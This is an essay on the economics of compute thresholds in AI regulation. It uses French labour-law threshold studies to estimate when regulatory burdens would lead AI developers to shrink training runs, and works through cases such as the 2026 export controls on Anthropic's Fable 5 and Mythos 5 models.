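### French firms and the fiftieth employee

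Under French labour law, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council (a body of elected staff representatives) with its own budget, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow a formal plan for larger rounds of redundancies. These duties are heavier than disclosure and closer to the EU's requirements for systemic-risk models.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). More than twice as many manufacturing firms had 49 employees as had 50, the size at which additional labour rules apply. Using a model in which more productive managers run larger firms, they estimated that these rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset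 the burden.

Few firms have 49 employees, so most of that loss comes from the implicit tax on every firm above the threshold and from adjustments in wages and employment across the economy. The number of firms clustered just below a threshold is therefore a poor measure of a rule's total effect. A compute threshold could likewise be expensive for the developers above it without changing what they built, even if few others stayed below it to avoid the duties.

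Some of the firms clustered at 49 employees may actually have more. Claire-Lise Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier (2010) found that the jump at 50 was much weaker in payroll records than in the figures that firms gave to the tax authorities. Firms may have counted part-time or temporary staff in whatever way kept them below 50. AI developers have similar room to adjust their figures for training compute, because they make their own estimates and the EU accepts errors of up to 30%. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might report 9.5 × 10^24 without changing how it trained the model.

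In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen linked French firms to their patents. They found that the share of firms that innovate, which normally rises with size, drops sharply just below 50 employees. An invention that made a firm near that threshold grow could also bring it under more regulation.

Larger firms might differ from smaller ones in other ways, so the three economists also looked at what happened when demand for a firm's products rose for reasons outside its control. Firms usually patent more when demand rises, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. The economists estimated that the regulation acted like a 2.5% tax on profit and lowered innovation across the economy by more than 5%.

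Most of the lost innovation was in patents that other inventors rarely cite. A firm with 48 employees has little reason to pursue a small improvement that would bring it to 51, because the new duties would cancel the gain. A major invention that would take it to 200 employees is still worth pursuing. The threshold therefore changed the kind of research these firms did as well as the amount.

AI developers below 10^25 FLOP could face the same choice. A developer with a successful model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP might postpone a modest round of reinforcement learning that would take the model over the threshold, but it would have less reason to hold back from training a new model with five times the compute. If the French pattern holds, a threshold would discourage small upgrades near it and hardly affect large increases in compute.

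### What carries over to AI

The three settings differ in ways that matter for the size of any effect.

| | American listed companies | French firms | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Value of shares held by outsiders | Number of employees | Training compute |
| Duties at the threshold | Disclosure and audits | Works council, profit sharing and others | From public reports to evaluations and security |
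| Ways to stay below | Pay out cash, keep shares with insiders, invest less | Hire fewer people, use temporary staff | Train less, count favourably, use other methods |
| Effect on the product | Usually none | Lower output | Weaker model |
| Firms available for study | Thousands | Nearly all firms in France | About a dozen developers above 10^25 in mid-2025 |

The clearest reason to expect less avoidance in AI is that a developer that trains with less compute sells a weaker model, whereas a listed company can move shares to insiders without affecting its customers. For a laboratory competing to have the best model, this could outweigh any of the costs estimated so far. It matters less to a company that was never going to lead. Cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^25 would set such a firm back by about a month of algorithmic progress, which may be no worse than staying at 49 workers is for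 a French firm.

AI developers also pass their thresholds faster. A French firm growing by 5% a year takes about four years to go from 45 employees to 55, and during that time its managers can decide to stop at 49. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer goes from 8 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months. If it trains one large model a year, it will probably skip that range without having to decide whether to stay below the threshold.

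Developers with flat budgets move more slowly, spending around 16 months in the same range if better chips alone give them about 1.4 times as much compute each year. So bunching is most likely among slow-growing, mid-sized firms, which are also the firms whose compute outsiders know least about.

A firm's history also matters. Ewens and his co-authors found that regulatory costs influenced private companies' decisions about whether to list more than listed companies' decisions about whether to leave the market. A company that already publishes audited accounts has paid for the accountants and disclosed sensitive information, so it gains little by leaving.

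Similarly, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have already built the systems they need to comply above 10^25, and making one model smaller wouldn't let them shut those systems down. A developer with no model above the threshold could still avoid the entire expense. The evidence from other industries is therefore most relevant to a company's first large model, but the public data include hardly any first large models from companies that faced the EU's duties when they planned the training run.

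## How large a burden would change research plans

There is almost no public data on how a company plans its first large model under the EU's duties, but we can still work out how heavy the duties would have to be to change such a plan. The dollar figures depend on assumed sales and margins, but anyone with better figures can put them into the same formulas.

### The decision rule

A developer that wants to make money stays below a threshold when its crossing cost, C, exceeds its avoidance cost, A. Crossing cost has five parts:

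C = S + D + P + I − B

S is the cost of staff and evaluations. The estimates in the sections on American and EU law ranged from $50,000 a year for answering a questionnaire to $7 million for a company building testing and security teams almost from scratch.

D is the value of delay, meaning the profit a developer loses because the duties hold up its release.

P is the expected penalty, which is the possible fines multiplied by the chance of being fined. It should also include the profit at risk if an authority takes the model off the market.

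I, the cost of disclosure, is the hardest to estimate. One way to estimate it is from what a rival could gain. If a month's lead is worth $200 million to a laboratory, and a report has a one in 20 chance of leaking something that gives a rival that month, the expected cost is $10 million.

B is the burden of duties the developer would bear anyway, because of another model, another law or its own policy. For example, Anthropic already bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on later models for 14 days, with safety work exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A law requiring a 60-day wait would therefore add 46 days. Counting a company's own policy in B can understate what the law adds, though, because without the law the company could drop that policy when it became inconvenient.

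The cost of staying below a compute threshold is the profit lost by selling a weaker model, plus the cost of recovering capability by other methods, plus any remaining legal risk, minus the savings on chip rental.

A developer can also avoid the duties by keeping its model out of the region where they apply, so a regional law cannot cost it more than the profit it makes there. If that profit is smaller than A, the developer will leave the region rather than shrink a training run.

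A marginal developer is one whose A is small enough for realistic duties to exceed it. Whether the duties change research direction depends almost entirely on how many such developers there are and how much compute they would give up.

### What a day of delay is worth

In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. A model responsible for a tenth of that would bring in about $13 million a day. At that rate, it would take less than an hour and a half to bring in $750,000, which is what the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting rule might have cost all companies together in a year.

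In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. A tenth of a day's revenue has since grown to about $18 million.

But a day's delay doesn't cost the developer a full day's revenue. The loss is closer to:

D = days of delay × sales per day × share of sales lost for good × share of sales left after the cost of serving customers

The last share matters because an unreleased model uses no chips to answer customers. If half of sales are left after paying for those chips, the $13 million becomes $6.4 million.

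The share of sales lost for good depends mostly on what rivals do. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argues that laboratories recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If rivals keep to their schedules, each day of delay permanently removes a day of high-margin sales. If a law delays every laboratory equally, the high-margin months start later, and each laboratory loses much less than it would under an order against it alone. American laboratories would still lose ground to developers outside the rule, and Amodei thinks they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

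A duty also causes delay only if the developer can't do the work during training or alongside its own tests. Developers can usually write a safety framework in that time, but if they need an official's signature, they have to wait for it however well they plan.

### A leading laboratory

Suppose a laboratory with Anthropic's May revenue plans a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the level Sacks attributes to leading models. Renting the chips would cost about $700 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Assume the model will bring in a tenth of the laboratory's revenue, $4.7 billion, during one year at the frontier, and that half of that will remain after the cost of serving customers.

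To keep this model below 10^25 FLOP, the laboratory would have to cut its training compute by 99%, which would put the model about four years behind if algorithmic efficiency triples annually. Distillation and inference scaling would make up some of that gap. If the smaller model kept a quarter of the sales, which seems generous, the laboratory would lose about $1.8 billion in profit and save $0.7 billion in chip rental. Avoiding the threshold would therefore cost it about $1.1 billion.

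Crossing the threshold would cost the laboratory far less than the break-even burden because it already has models above every threshold, with security, reporting and governance in place. Evaluating and documenting one more model might cost $1.4 million, and the laboratory would do most of that work anyway. Adding the $10 million for disclosure brings the total to about $11 million, a hundredth of the break-even burden. A week's delay would add $45 million and still leave the total far below that burden.

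The break-even figure depends on how well a smaller model sells. It falls to about $0.5 billion if the smaller model keeps half the sales, and rises to $1.7 billion if it keeps none. Those amounts are equivalent to delays of about 75 and 260 days. The dollar figures grow with the laboratory's revenue, while the number of days changes much less.

The laboratory would probably respond to a heavy burden that applied only in the EU by withholding the model there, not by shrinking the training run. If a fifth of the model's sales were in the EU, withholding it would reduce the laboratory's profit by about $0.5 billion, less than half of what shrinking the model would cost.

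### A mid-sized developer near 10^25

By contrast, the 40-person company from the section on EU costs, which plans a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, expects sales of $20 million a year for two years. After spending half of that total on serving customers, it would have $20 million left.

If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, stopping at 10^25 FLOP would put the company's model about 4.4 months behind. It would also save $3.5 million in chip rental. Since the company wanted the extra compute, it must have expected that compute to earn back at least $3.5 million, or 17.5% of its profit from the model. If the smaller model loses a quarter of its sales, the company gives up $5 million in profit and saves $3.5 million in rental, so its avoidance cost is $1.5 million.

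Its crossing cost in the first year might look like this:

| Part of the crossing cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff and evaluations, starting from little but with the EU code's exemptions | $4.2 million |
| Delay of 28 days, with half the sales lost for good | $0.4 million |
| Expected penalties, at a 1% chance of the maximum fine | $0.2 million |
| Disclosure, an allowance | $0.2 million |
| Work it would do anyway, assumed to be a third of the first row | −$1.4 million |
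| **Net crossing cost** | **$3.6 million** |

On these figures, the company should stay below 10^25. A second year of duties would strengthen the case. Even if the company already had testing and security teams, crossing would cost it about $1.8 million, slightly more than it would lose by stopping.

The company should instead cross the threshold if the smaller model would lose more than about 36% of its sales, because every extra ten percentage points of lost sales adds $2 million to the cost of staying below it. Losses that large are quite possible in a market where customers compare benchmark scores. The company might also prefer to pay for compliance this year if it plans a much larger model next year and will need the same staff then.

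The size of the planned run matters as much as the sales figures. With the formula from the discussion of notches, in which the loss grows with the square of the cut, the $1.5 million loss gives the largest run worth cutting to 10^25:

| Net crossing cost | Largest planned run worth cutting |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $1.5 million | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| $3.6 million | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| $7 million | 2.1 × 10^25 |

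For firms like this one, the EU's duties could affect planned runs of up to about twice the threshold, while a notice requirement alone would affect runs up to about a tenth above it. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 had nine models between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, released over a little more than two years. Some were made by large companies that could easily pay to comply, so there are probably only a few developers a year whose plans the duties might change. That number should rise as chips get cheaper.

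### An open-weight developer with little revenue

Suppose a research group gives its models away, depends on grants, and has $8.4 million for chips, enough for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The useful question is how good a model it can train with that budget, since it isn't maximising profit.

The duties cost it less than they cost the company above. It loses no sales from delay, and it publishes most of its methods anyway. If it pays half the wages assumed for the mid-sized company, the same staff and evaluations cost $2.1 million. But if it has to take that money from its chip budget, it can afford only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too little to train a model large enough for the duties to apply.

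The break-even burden here is the rent for the compute above the threshold, which is $1.4 million, or $0.7 million for every 10^24 FLOP. If the burden is higher, crossing the threshold would leave the group with less compute than staying below it. Even a slightly lower burden could persuade the group to stop at 10^25, because it could spend the savings on better data. A group planning 1.5 × 10^25 would have a break-even of $3.5 million and could reasonably cross. If chip prices halve in about two years, both break-evens will halve too, but evaluators' salaries probably won't.

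A company that sells access to its model can respond to a newly discovered danger by monitoring users or blocking requests. A group can do neither once it has published its model's parameters, so if its own risk criteria required such measures, it might have to keep the parameters private. That would defeat the purpose of its project, and no estimate of staff hours includes this loss.

| | Leading laboratory | Mid-sized developer | Open-weight developer |
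|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run | 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Net crossing cost under the EU's duties | $11 million | $3.6 million | $2.1 million |
| Break-even burden | $1.1 billion | $1.5 million | $1.4 million |
| Break-even under other assumptions | $0.5 billion if the small model keeps half its sales, $1.7 billion if it keeps none | $0.5 million if the small model loses 20% of sales, $5.5 million if it loses 45% | $0.7 million if chip prices halve, $3.5 million for a planned run of 1.5 × 10^25 |

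### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The laboratory's break-even burden is so large that no reporting duty comes near it, but governments can impose much heavier burdens. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain export licences before any foreign person could use them. The order was an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it disabled both models for everyone.

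The department lifted the controls about 18 days later, on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

If Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, the suspension cost about $230 million in sales, or $115 million after subtracting the cost of serving customers. The $115 million is roughly 80 times the $1.4 million allowed above for evaluating and documenting a new model. Both loss figures are probably too high, since some customers would have switched to Anthropic's older models.

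*Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue in the third quarter was 45% higher than in the second, which thezvi considers slow for Anthropic. He attributes the slow growth mainly to stronger competition and customers' dislike of some of its models, and also mentions Fable's data retention as a problem. The suspension may have contributed too, but quarterly totals don't show how much.

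Commerce cited possible jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) as grounds for the order. Training compute had nothing to do with it. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, though Anthropic disputed how serious it was. A model with the same skills and flaw would have been just as exposed to the order if Anthropic had trained it with a tenth of the compute.

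Other interventions this year were similar. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its earlier Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal power to block a release and no fixed threshold for doing so. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Burdens like these give a laboratory reason to strengthen its safeguards and find out who its customers are, but not to train a smaller model. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that similar actions could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A burden can push a developer under a compute threshold only if it is heavier than the developer's avoidance cost and ends when the developer uses less compute.

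### Changes that would tip each case

Premarket approval at a compute threshold could meet both conditions. To change the leading laboratory's plans, approval would have to take somewhere between 75 and 260 days if rivals could release freely, and longer if everyone had to wait. The mid-sized developer would lose about $2.5 million in profit from a 90-day wait if it never recovered the sales, and would pay $1 million a month in salaries before the model earned anything. The danger for the open-weight group is that an authority refuses consent. A 20% chance of refusal would put $1.7 million of its chip budget at risk, which exceeds its break-even.

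Amodei's proposed waiting period would be a lighter burden than it looks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a much more capable new model could do no work on later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except safety work. The developer could still sell it. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, going without it for the extra 76 days (90 less the 14 Anthropic already observes) would set the laboratory back about eight days, a delay worth about $50 million.

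The waiting period also depends on capability, so a laboratory couldn't avoid it by using a smaller training run. It might instead release models in smaller steps, none of them "much more capable" than the last. Amodei's broader proposal also uses capability as the trigger, blocking training or deployment when capability gets ahead of safety. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to caps on compute and that he gives no values for the thresholds.

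Strict liability makes a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime and that the EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December. Liability that applies to models of every size adds nothing to the cost of crossing a threshold. If a law restricted it to models above 10^25 FLOP, a one in 500 chance each year of a $1 billion judgment would have an expected cost of $2 million a year, enough to change the mid-sized developer's plans.

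In practice a company that small would go bankrupt long before paying $1 billion, so its owners would care about only part of the risk unless the law required insurance. An open-weight developer would be in a worse position, because it might be liable for versions of its model that strangers had modified.

Audits would change the smaller developers' plans if the law has no revenue test. The audit in Illinois's SB 315 might cost $1.15 million a year, which would be negligible for the leading laboratory. Added to the EU's duties at 10^25 FLOP, it would raise the size of the largest training run worth shrinking to stay below that threshold from 1.8 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the mid-sized developer, and from 1.3 to about 1.5 × 10^25 for the open-weight group.

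A lower threshold would have a larger effect, because it would reach developers for whom compute is a minor expense. The Future Society estimated in 2023 that complying would cost about €820,000 for a model at 10^24 FLOP. Renting the chips to train such a model would cost about $0.7 million at Heim and Koessler's price, so compliance would cost more than the training run.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September, goes further than any of these changes. It would halt all training, modification and fine-tuning of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had issued safety rules. People who recklessly broke the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Heffernan (2026) reports in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile opinion piece, that neither chamber's version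 had received a hearing or a vote. No avoidance cost in the three cases would outweigh that penalty. While the pause lasted, even the leading laboratory would have to direct its researchers toward getting more out of less than 10^25 FLOP.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 requires a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but never formally removed it, and according to National Law Review, the department could revive it without notice. A developer could avoid the rule by using less compute or by publishing its model's parameters, though publication might be the opposite of what the government wanted.

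### Softening the jump

Legislators who want the information without the avoidance have several ways to make crossing a threshold less abrupt. Each gives something up.

A revenue test is the simplest option. With the $500 million test that California uses, neither the mid-sized developer nor the open-weight group would owe the expensive duties. If the law still required a notice from them, only a company planning a run below about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have reason to shrink the run to avoid the notice. A Utah bill, HB 286, used the same figure, and Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* reports that AI companies did not seem particularly worried about the bill. The drawback of a revenue test is that the regulator learns little about a dangerous model if its developer has no sales.

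Legislators could also phase in the duties at several compute levels. If the law split the $3.6 million burden into four equal steps, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the formula above implies that the deepest cut in compute worth making would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But twice as wide a range of planned runs would be affected, and if developers' plans were spread evenly, the total compute they cut would be the same. Phasing in the duties over time, with the heaviest starting at release, would let a developer leave the parameters unprotected during training.

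Developers can rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but only after it applies to them. If the mid-sized developer had an even chance of persuading the Commission that its model carries no systemic risk, and the decision took six months, it would expect to save about $0.7 million in first-year compliance costs and spend $0.1 million making its case. The largest run worth cutting to avoid the duties would fall only from 1.8 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A quick decision based on published criteria would help far more, but the Commission would have to commit to a view of which capabilities are dangerous.

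A threshold that rises on a schedule would keep smaller firms out of the rules as chips get cheaper. Some theory supports adapting limits over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that people learn about both by scaling it up and by waiting, and find that an adaptive cap on its growth rate gives the best worst-case guarantee. Their cap binds every developer, whereas a compute threshold only triggers duties, so the result supports adapting limits in general more than any particular schedule.

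A known schedule would give developers a reason to wait. If the threshold rose fivefold a year, in line with the largest training runs, a developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid the duties by postponing it for three months. Improving algorithms would be a larger problem. After two years the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency had tripled each year, a developer could avoid the duties by training just below that threshold, and its model would be as capable as one trained today with about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the compute Sacks attributes to the current leaders.
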